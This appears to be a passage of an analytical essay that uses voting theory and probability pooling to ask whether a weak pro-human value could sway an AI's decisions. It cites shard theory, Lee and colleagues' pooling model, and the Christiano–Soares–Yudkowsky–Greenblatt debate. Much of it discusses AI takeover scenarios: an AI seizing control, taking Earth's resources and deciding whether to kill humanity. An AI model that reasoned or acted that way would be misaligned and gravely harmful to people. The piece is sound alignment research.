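In Pope and Turner's shard theory, values are *shards*, which become active in particular situations. A person who has often enjoyed juice develops a juice shard, which makes plans that lead to juice more likely. Pope and Turner describe active shards as bidding for and against plans, but give no formula for combining the bids. They expect a shard's strength to vary with the situation. For example, someone might avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket because seeing sweets would activate a shard that conflicts with their longer-term plans. In voting terms, members' weights would change from one proposal to the next, and some members could influence which proposals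 come up.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, treats goals as subagents that bargain with each other. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests that even an unsophisticated goal could keep its influence while others become more intelligent, because it secured that influence early. Ngo compares this to childhood goals that still affect an adult's behaviour. Ngo assumes that goals have some awareness of their own situation, and considers this plausible for something as broad as a worldview but less so for smaller components. Ngo calls the whole approach speculative.

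Ngo later proposed using prediction markets for forecasts, auctions for choosing plans and voting for comparing values. The vote would use Newberry and Ord's lottery, in which a member's chance of deciding equals its share of the votes, so no component with a positive weight would be a dummy.

*Hierarchical Agency* argues that there is still no good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. A model in which subagents vote on a contract is not enough, because it produces a contract rather than another agent that could itself be part of something larger.

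Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer the most precise of these models. Each component is a set of probabilities, one for each possible outcome, and a higher probability means that the component favours that outcome more. The agent combines them by *logarithmic pooling*:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × ... × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z

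Here P(o) is the agent's probability of outcome o, Pᵢ(o) is component i's probability, and βᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities also add up to 1. The alternative, *linear pooling*, takes an ordinary weighted average of the probabilities. Lee and colleagues point out that this amounts to drawing one component at random to decide, as in Newberry and Ord's lottery.

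Suppose two components with equal weight each give option X a probability of 60%. Each gives its own second choice 39.99% and the other's second choice 0.01%. Linear pooling leaves X at 60% and gives each second choice 20%. Logarithmic pooling raises X to 98%, because it sharply lowers the probability of any option that one component gives a probability near zero.

Lee and colleagues judge whether a component benefits from joining an agent by taking the logarithm of the probability that the component gives each outcome. They compare the average of this logarithm under the pooled probabilities with its average under the component's own. In this example the average rises from −0.67 to −0.60 for both components, so both benefit. They prove that the components can never all benefit under linear pooling, or when there are only two possible outcomes, as in a yes-or-no vote.

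### How much can a weak component do under each method?

Suppose an AI has three components with weights of 52, 45 and 3, and must choose between plans A and B. Let K be the component with the smallest weight.

| Method | What each component contributes | When K makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | A vote for A or B | Never |
| Adding weighted scores | A score for each plan | When its weighted preference is opposed to the others' net preference and larger than it |
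| Pooling probabilities and sampling | A probability for each plan | Always, unless its probabilities are the same as those of the others' pool |

In a majority vote, K is a dummy, like the third member of the 52/45/3 council, because the first component always determines the outcome.

Now suppose each component scores both plans from 0 to 10, and the AI picks the plan with the higher weighted total. The first component scores A two points above B, which adds 2 × 52 = 104 in favour of A. The second scores B two points above A, which adds 2 × 45 = 90 in favour of B, so A leads by 14. If K scores B ten points above A, it adds 10 × 3 = 30 in favour of B, and B wins by 16. If K scores B only four points higher, it adds 12, and A still wins. If the first two components both score A two points higher, A leads by 194, and K cannot change the result because it can add at most 30 in favour of B.

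A majority vote is a special case of this method in which every component always favours one plan by the same amount. If that amount is one point, the first two components together always favour one plan by at least 52 − 45 = 7 points, so K is a dummy again. K gains influence only because its preference can be much stronger than theirs.

Adding scores can still leave a large minority with nothing. Ngo gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of their preferences gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight, even if the weights are almost equal. If the weights are exactly equal, every way of dividing the cake between them scores the same.

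Under pooling, by contrast, K affects the probabilities even when it does not change the most likely plan. Suppose the first two components each give A a probability of 90%, and K gives it 1%. Including K lowers the AI's probability of choosing A from 90% to 87.3% under linear pooling and to 88.0% under logarithmic pooling.

The two methods differ more when K gives a plan a very low probability. If K's probability for A falls from 1% to one in a million, the linear figure stays at 87.3%, but the logarithmic one falls to 84.8%. Under logarithmic pooling, a probability of exactly zero would amount to a veto, however small K's weight. Lee and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every component gives every outcome a nonzero probability.

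K keeps this influence only if the AI chooses at random. If the AI always takes the most likely plan, it chooses A in all these examples, with or without K. Logarithmic pooling then amounts to adding up the components' scores for each plan, where a score is the logarithm of the probability the component assigns to that plan. K changes the choice only if it outweighs the others' net preference.

Logarithmic pooling also fits how language models produce text. A model's last layer scores each possible next word or part of a word, and a standard formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. Lee and colleagues note that if the scores are a sum of several contributions, the probabilities are exactly a logarithmic pool. This makes pooling a more natural description of a language model's output than voting. But this result applies to one word at a time and does not show that the contributions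 correspond to values.

### What do neural networks have in common with voting?

Weighted voting has one exact link to neural networks. A *threshold unit* is a simple artificial neuron that receives inputs of 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. It outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If no weight is negative, the unit is a weighted voting game in which the inputs are the members, a 1 is a yes vote, and the threshold is the quota.

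Mathematicians who study such functions use much of the same vocabulary. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) describes threshold functions as weighted majorities and a function that depends on only one input as a dictator. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) defines an input's *influence* as the probability that flipping that input changes the output. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, the influence of each input to a threshold unit is its Banzhaf index. A different probability distribution over the inputs gives the Shapley-Shubik index. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) extends influence to groups of inputs, with a measure that equals the Banzhaf index for a group of one.

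The Banzhaf indices also come close to identifying the unit. In the early 1960s, Chow proved that one number for each input and one for the unit as a whole are enough to distinguish any threshold function from all others. According to *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* (2018), the input numbers are essentially the Banzhaf indices. The other number corresponds to how often the unit outputs 1, which is Coleman's power of a collectivity to act. Two voting rules that match on all these numbers are therefore the same game.

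Negative weights are easy to include. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if 2a + 2b − c is at least 2, where each input is 0 or 1. An input of c = 1 counts against the proposal, so we can treat c as a member who votes yes when c = 0. The game is then [3; 2, 2, 1]. Any two members can pass the proposal, so the third input has the same influence as each of the others, despite having half their weight and the opposite sign.

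Comparing a neural network unit to a voting body doesn't show that an AI's values can be treated as its members. A unit's inputs are signals from other parts of the network, not whole values, and units in modern networks usually produce a range of outputs instead of just 0 or 1. The Banzhaf index also counts every combination of inputs equally, but some combinations occur far more often than others, so an input with a high index might rarely change the output in practice.

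A network built entirely from threshold units, each of which takes a weighted vote, may still not be a weighted voting game as a whole. For example, suppose a proposal passes if A and B both support it, or if C and D both do. No list of weights can express this rule, but three threshold units can. One outputs 1 if A and B both vote yes, another does the same for C and D, and a third outputs 1 if either of the first two does.

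### Do trained networks have separate goals?

The values of one small network could, to some extent, be treated as members of a voting body. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

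The researchers tested whether they could predict the network's choice in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They used the distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line and path distances from the point where the routes split to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the path.

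The researchers then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. At one layer, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of internal signals) tracked where the cheese was. They replaced these signals with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 signals was often enough to send the network towards a different part of the maze.

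This is good evidence that the cheese goal was partly separable from the rest of the network, since the researchers could redirect it without retraining. But the information was spread over several channels rather than held in a single unit with a single weight. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have carried information about its location. Mini and colleagues did not isolate a matching circuit for the corner goal.

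The results also don't show whether the two goals had fixed weights. The cheese goal may have gained weight when the cheese was near, or its weight may have stayed constant while its preference became stronger. If a network adds weighted scores, only the product of weight and preference affects what it does, so its choices alone are not enough to distinguish these two explanations. Ecoffet and Lehman had a similar problem with ethical theories and had to choose a way to rescale the theories' scores, which have no common scale.

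Training may also change several weights at once. Lee and colleagues analyse the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make hostile responses easier to draw out. Suppose training gives a helpful component more weight while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same. They prove that either some opposing component must gain weight or other components on the helpful side must lose it. If training can change behaviour substantially, no opposing component has to grow. They also say that their components need not match any circuit or personality inside a real model.

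### How many components are there?

Power indices require a list of members. A parliament has an official list, but an AI does not, and dividing the same AI into members in different ways can give very different results.

Lee and colleagues prove that any set of probabilities can come from any number of distinct components. Suppose an AI chooses plan A 90% of the time, and two components of equal weight combine by logarithmic pooling. The components might give A probabilities of 96.4% and 75%, so that both favour it, or 99.86% and 10%, so that one opposes it. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from the AI's choices in this situation whether any component opposes A.

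In their work on false names, Aziz and colleagues show how power indices change when one member of a voting game splits into two. They start with three members who have two votes each, and split one into two members with one vote each. The table gives the total share of power for the member that splits.

| Quota | Before the split | After, Shapley-Shubik | After, normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
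| 6 | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

At a quota of 6, everyone has a veto, so the two halves are two of four equal members. At a quota of 5, each half changes the outcome only when both of the other members vote yes and the other half votes no. Splitting a member can also move the indices in opposite directions. If the first member of [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] splits into two equal halves, their combined Shapley-Shubik share is 33.3%, down from 40%, but their combined normalised Banzhaf share is 33.3%, up from 29.4%.

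Aziz and colleagues prove limits on these changes. If a game has n members before one of them splits in two, that member's new total share lies between:

- 2/(n + 1) and 2n/(n + 1) times the old share on the Shapley-Shubik index.
- 1/n and 2 times the old share on the normalised Banzhaf index.

With three members, the Shapley-Shubik limits are 1/2 and 3/2, which equal the changes at quotas of 5 and 6. To prove the lower limit, suppose one of n members is split into two halves. In any order of joining where the original member was pivotal, the halves can take its place in either order, and one of them must be pivotal. Each old order therefore gives at least two new ones. Since the extra member makes n + 1 times as many orders possible, the halves' combined power is at least 2/(n + 1) of the original member's.

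Splitting into many parts can have a much larger effect on the Banzhaf index. The shareholder with 200 votes among 2,000 single-vote shareholders had 99.8% of the normalised Banzhaf power. If it split into 200 members with one vote each, every member would have equal power, and the 200 members' combined share would be 9%, the same as their share of the votes. Gafni and colleagues show that such a split can reduce a member's power by an arbitrarily large factor.

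Splitting a member creates a different voting body only if the parts can disagree. If the 200 parts always voted together, every decision would be the same as before, and measured power would fall only because of the assumption that they vote independently. An AI's concern for honesty, for example, could have nearly all the power if counted as one component and far less if counted as hundreds of separate habits. Pope and Turner describe a shard as a loose collection of smaller ones that do not all favour the same results, which makes it harder to choose how to count it.

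Adding scores or pooling probabilities does not avoid the problem. Under both methods, splitting a component into parts with the same preferences leaves the AI's choices unchanged, but it can change which components seem to matter. In the earlier example, K added 30 points in favour of plan B and overcame a lead of 14. If K were two components that each added 15, removing either one would leave 15 points, still enough for B to win, so neither would be decisive even though removing both would change the result.

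### Has anyone measured the power of an AI's values?

No one appears to have published a power index of an AI's own values. The closest work applies power indices to other parts of AI systems.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) measures the authority of *principals*, the parties who can authorise what a system of AI agents does. It divides credit equally within each minimal winning coalition and gives each principal its largest share from any of them. In [60; 48, 37, 15], where a decision needs the first member and at least one other, all three members get 1/2, although their Shapley-Shubik values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Because the measure describes only a principal's most favourable case, it would not show how often a weak value affects an AI's decisions.

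*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices for explaining AI systems, includes an example in which all three inputs get a Banzhaf score of zero because their effects cancel out. In a weighted voting game, a member with influence cannot score zero, because an extra yes vote never makes a proposal fail. But an AI's components may help an action in some situations and hinder it in others. Suppose an AI acts only when exactly one of two components is active. Activating the first causes the action if the second is inactive and prevents it if the second is active. The first component's average effect is therefore zero, even though activating it always changes the result.

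## When would a weak pro-human value decide what an AI does?

A weak pro-human value would decide an AI's choice if the AI's other values were indifferent or evenly divided. It could also do so if the AI considered how strongly each value favoured an option. But if the AI decided by weighted vote and most of its other values leaned against humans, a weak pro-human value would almost never change the result.

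Researchers debate a version of this question when they discuss what a superintelligent AI might do after taking control from humans. Developers train AIs on huge amounts of human writing, so such an AI might keep a slight regard for people. Some researchers think this could keep humanity alive, because sparing it would take so little of the AI's resources. Others doubt that the regard would last, or that it would do people any good. Neither side uses power indices, but they disagree partly about how an AI would combine a weak value with stronger ones.

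### Why a slight regard might be enough

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no interest in humans would kill them while gathering resources. It could use the energy in living things as well as energy from the sun, and people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. The AI's main loss from sparing people would be time, because it would have to expand more slowly to keep Earth habitable. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

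If sparing humanity took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend far more than that on minor goals such as treating fictional characters well.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints a longer exchange between the two. Christiano uses *kindness* to mean concern for what existing weak agents want. He measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend helping them or, if the agent resembles an economy of subagents, by the fraction of subagents that are kind. He thinks humans, his only example of intelligent minds, would spend well over a millionth of their resources this way, so he finds it strange to be confident that an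 AI would spend less than a trillionth.

Christiano adds that an agent with many unrelated preferences is more likely to have at least one that is kind. Training also favors kindness in ways that human evolution did not, since AIs learn to imitate people who are known to be kind, and being kind to humans is rewarded during training. Very slight kindness takes almost no resources, so competition would hardly select against it.

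Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, thinks human kindness depended on many accidents of human history. Christiano counts about ten in Yudkowsky's account, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people. Christiano replies that a long list makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would have their own lists, and a sum of many independent factors varies less than a single one.

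One opposing argument did persuade him. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, but developers keep training AIs as the AIs become smarter. If kindness were a handicap in training, enough training would remove it. He concludes that such arguments might lower the chance of slight kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but not to almost zero. Humans are only one species, so they are weak evidence for any particular figure, but they do count against being nearly certain that kindness never arises.

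*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human data might give AIs about as much concern for humanity as humans would have for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People would probably not let the octopuses die out if saving them took very few resources, but might not give them much of the universe. Humanity could likewise survive without regaining control of its future.

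### Why it might not help

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. His main reason is that there are many ways to care about what weak agents want, and few of them would be good for humans. For example, an AI might grant every wish, which would harm all but the most careful people. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

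Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. Someone with a small budget for helping others can therefore spend it on something they consider better than what the recipients want.

Christiano answered that most people would change their approach if the creatures they were helping hated the result. He said that respecting others usually includes letting them run their own lives, and he does not think an AI needs a perfect theory of human preferences to avoid killing everyone. Soares was more worried that people might agree to each step and still end up with an outcome they would never have chosen. The exchange made Soares somewhat more open to the possibility that an AI would keep the existing humans and alter them to suit itself.

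In the same exchange, Oliver Habryka also objected that an AI might start with something like kindness and then reconsider what the concept means. It could decide that beings who already exist deserve no special treatment over better ones it could create. Christiano doubted that humans, given enough time to reflect, would collectively give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures in this way.

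Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues against the idea that an AI would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. If an AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce its energy by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. He could, but whether he wants to matters far more than how much money he has. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are many more possible gifts than that.

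This answers the argument from size well, which is all Yudkowsky intends, but it does not show that an AI would lack the wish. He points out that an AI with the wish would not need a large solar system anyway, because human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

*Book Review* summarises the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humans would not be an AI's best tools, trading partners or even pets, since it could design something better for each purpose. A page in the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, considers an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the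 parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them too. The AI might also count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that partly humanlike values would act like a full set of human values with a low weight. If they are right, it hardly matters how much voting power the value has. A value that seems pro-human could decide every vote, and the AI could still produce a future that people would hate.

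### How far apart are the estimates?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He also estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, and that keeping them only as digital copies might take a trillionth.

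He gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared or because someone else would reward it. He also sees a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for one of these reasons:

- The AI is so impatient that even a month's delay seems expensive.
- Several AIs are racing to expand and cannot agree to slow down.
- Saving humans is such a low priority that the AI never gets round to it.

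Together these figures give a chance of about 70% (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. The rest of his 25% comes mostly from killing during the takeover and from AIs that want to harm people.

A reader who accepted the structure of this argument put the chance that an AI would have any such motive at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that it would come from training at only about 1%. The reader reasoned that if developers could make an AI care about humans in the right way, they could probably have prevented the takeover too. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either few deaths or extinction, because humans would fight back rather than wait for an AI's expansion to kill them.

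These are personal guesses, and the gap between 85% and 10–15% shows how little evidence there is to constrain them.

### Illustration: a pro-human component with 3% of the weight

Suppose an AI decides by weighted vote, its pro-human component K has 3 of 100 votes, and a proposal to protect humans needs 51 to pass. K is decisive when the other components in favour have 48 to 50 votes in total.

| Game | Totals from 48 to 50 that the others can form | K's swings | K's position |
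|---|---|---|---|
| [51; 40, 30, 27, 3] | None | 0 of 4 pairs of opposite votes, and 0 of 8 combinations in all | Dummy |
| [51; 49, 48, 3] | 48 and 49 | 2 of 4 combinations | Equal to both of the others |
| [51; 41, 30, 19, 7, 3] | 48 and 49 | 2 of 16 combinations | Equal to the component with 7 votes |

In the first game, any two of the larger components have at least 57 votes, while the largest and K together have only 43, so K never changes the outcome. The second is the same game as the 48/37/15 council, so K decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. K's weight is the same in all three games, so knowing that an AI gives humans 3% of the weight would not be enough to predict whether that weight affects its decisions.

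In the third game, K is decisive if the components with 41 and 7 votes are in favour and those with 30 and 19 are against, or the other way round. Suppose each of the four favours humans with probability p, independently of the others. Each of the two cases then has a probability of p²(1 − p)², so:

Probability that K is decisive = 2p²(1 − p)²

The table also shows how often the proposal passes with and without K's vote.

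| Chance that each other component favours humans | K is decisive | Proposal passes if K votes no | Proposal passes if K votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 8.8% | 17.2% | 26.0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

At 10%, K's support nearly doubles the chance that the AI protects humans, but the chance stays under 4%. At 90%, K is equally unlikely to matter, but humans are much safer because the stronger components already favour them.

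### Are the other values opposed or indifferent?

Christiano's argument is about an AI whose other values barely depend on whether humans survive. In the 50% row above, the components have no overall leaning but still vote, whereas a truly indifferent component might abstain.

If a decision needs only a majority of the votes cast, K wins 3 to 0 in any of the three games when all the others abstain. Under a fixed quota of 51, K's 3 votes are not nearly enough.

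K can easily lose control under the first rule. In the third game, if the component with 7 votes opposes the proposal while the other three abstain, K loses by 7 to 3. Yudkowsky expects such opposition. He thinks that even if an AI had a hundred separate drives, at least one would probably always benefit from a little more energy, which would be enough to make the AI want all the sunlight. That drive would count as a vote against leaving humans any sunlight, even if it involved no hostility to them.

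Unlike a vote, an AI's sum of weighted scores reflects how small the benefit is. Suppose K scores human survival 10 points above extinction. The other components, with 97% of the weight, care only about energy and score it from 0 for none of the sun's output to 10 for all of it. Leaving Earth its sunlight lowers their score by 4.5 billionths of a point.

- K adds 3 × 10 = 30 points in favour of sparing Earth.
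- The others subtract 97 × 10 × 0.00000000045, or about 0.0000004 points.

K wins by a factor of nearly 70 million, and would still win with any share of the weight above about half a billionth. K would lose a vote on the same question by 97 to 3. Christiano's case is therefore much stronger if an AI adds up scores than if it decides by weighted vote.

This calculation assumes that K's score for human survival grows in proportion to the value of everything else the AI could have. The reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes gave an example in which it doesn't. The AI loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses for its own purposes. With 8 billion people alive, it would give up as many as 8 million stars to spare them. But if it could eventually reach a billion galaxies like ours, a billionth of its resources would be one galaxy, with at least 100 billion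 stars worth 100 trillion points. An AI with these values would let everyone die to avoid a delay that lost it that many points.

An AI that gives up a small share of its resources therefore does not always take a small loss by its own values. Christiano avoids this problem by defining kindness as a share of resources, but his definition does not show that an AI's concern for humans would grow with its wealth.

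### What happens if the AI takes no decision about humans?

In all these examples, humans survive only if a proposal to keep them alive passes. Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that this is probably the right assumption. If an AI with complete power had no motive to keep people alive, its industry would eventually boil the oceans or take Earth apart, and humans would die even if no component had voted to kill them.

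If humans were safe by default instead, K might not have to do anything. Suppose the AI had no plans to expand and could harm humans only by passing a proposal with 51 votes. If all the other components abstained, the proposal would fail and humans would survive, with or without K.

The default matters even more when the quota is high. If any major plan needed 98 of the 100 votes, K would have a veto, because the others have only 97 between them. It could block any plan to take Earth apart, even in the first game, where it is a dummy at a quota of 51. But if expansion were already under way and stopping it needed 98 votes, K would need every other component to agree.

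### One decision or many?

An AI that can destroy humanity may face that choice repeatedly, for example each time it starts a new industrial project. A decision to spare everyone may last only until the next vote, when the AI could make the permanent decision to kill them.

The table shows the chance that humans survive a series of decisions in the third game if the other components vote anew on each decision. Humans survive only if a proposal to protect them passes every time.

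| Chance that each other component favours humans | K's vote | 1 decision | 10 decisions | 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always no | 43.8% | 0.03% | Practically 0% |
| 50% | Always yes | 56.3% | 0.3% | Practically 0% |
| 90% | Always no | 96.4% | 69% | 2.5% |
| 90% | Always yes | 98.0% | 82% | 13% |

At 50%, K's support raises the chance of surviving ten decisions about twelvefold, but only to 0.3%. Even when the other components strongly favour humans, K's occasional decisive votes can delay an eventual loss but not prevent it.

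Choosing a component at random to make each decision, with probability proportional to its weight, would give K some influence, but it would not solve the problem because hostile components could also be chosen. Suppose 97% of the weight favoured humans and a single hostile component had the other 3%. Over 100 independent draws, the hostile component would have about a 95% chance of being chosen at least once.

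Real decisions may not be independent. If the components always took the same sides, every vote would have the same result, and the chance of survival would be the same over many decisions as over one. K might also need to win only once if it could make the protection permanent, perhaps by building a settlement that the AI could not later dismantle. The order of decisions would then matter as much as K's weight.

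How much an AI would give up by sparing humans can also change from one decision to the next. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for an AI to kill everyone is a conflict with other powerful AIs, in which a delay of a few days could lose it a large share of what it stood to gain. A weaker AI might also kill many people to make its takeover safer. Greenblatt thinks a very small motive would do little to prevent deaths at that stage. A pro-human value might therefore be far too weak to protect people before the AI had won, even if it would be strong enough afterward.

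### Could humans survive for other reasons?

An AI might keep people alive because someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests that this could be aliens the AI meets later. He and Christiano also mention *acausal trade*, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would do. In Christiano's example, a civilisation that keeps control of its own AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have beaten their makers, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare humans.

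Ordinary trade with humans looks less promising. Yudkowsky compares it to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth $77 to Arnault, he would not pay that much if he could get one for less elsewhere. An AI could probably use Earth's sunlight to produce more than humans could offer in exchange for that sunlight.

Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he says most people would consider this death. Habryka thinks the argument from trade is stronger than the argument from kindness. But humans can offer an AI something only if there is some chance that they keep control, so trade cannot replace solving alignment.

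If any of these reasons were enough, humans could survive even if K were a dummy. Their survival would then depend on the payments or on the AI's beliefs about other civilisations, and K could not protect them if the payments stopped or the beliefs changed.

### Would a reflective AI keep a voting structure?

A superintelligent AI might notice that its values were voting and replace the vote with something more consistent. It would have good reason to, because majority voting can go round in circles. Suppose the components in [51; 49, 48, 3] rank three plans as follows:

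| Component | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 votes | A | B | C |
| 48 votes | B | C | A |
| K, 3 votes | C | A | B |

Plan A beats plan B by 52 votes to 48, B beats plan C by 97 to 3, and C beats A by 51 to 49. An AI that started with plan A would vote to replace it with C, then C with B, then B with A. If each change used up resources, the AI would end up with its original plan and fewer resources.

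Yudkowsky similarly argues that even an AI content with limited results might build a more ambitious successor, since the successor would also achieve those results. According to the supplement to the 2025 book, a small preference for human welfare probably would not survive once an AI began to modify itself.

The objection is a convincing reason not to treat a vote as the permanent structure of a superintelligent mind. But what would happen to K depends on how the AI replaced the vote. If the AI's values voted on the replacement, K's existing power would matter. In the first game, the others could choose a new arrangement without K, whose vote never changes the result. In the second, either large component could outvote the other with K's help, so the new arrangement might include a promise to protect humans in exchange for K's vote. But the two large components could also agree with each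 other and leave K out.

If K kept any weight in an AI that added up scores, the change could even help K, because a value that had been a dummy could now decide the outcome whenever the option it favoured scored only slightly worse on the other values. Christiano's definition of kindness seems to allow for this, since it also counts subagents that were kind before they bargained with the others. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the bargain might preserve K's weight while changing what K favours.
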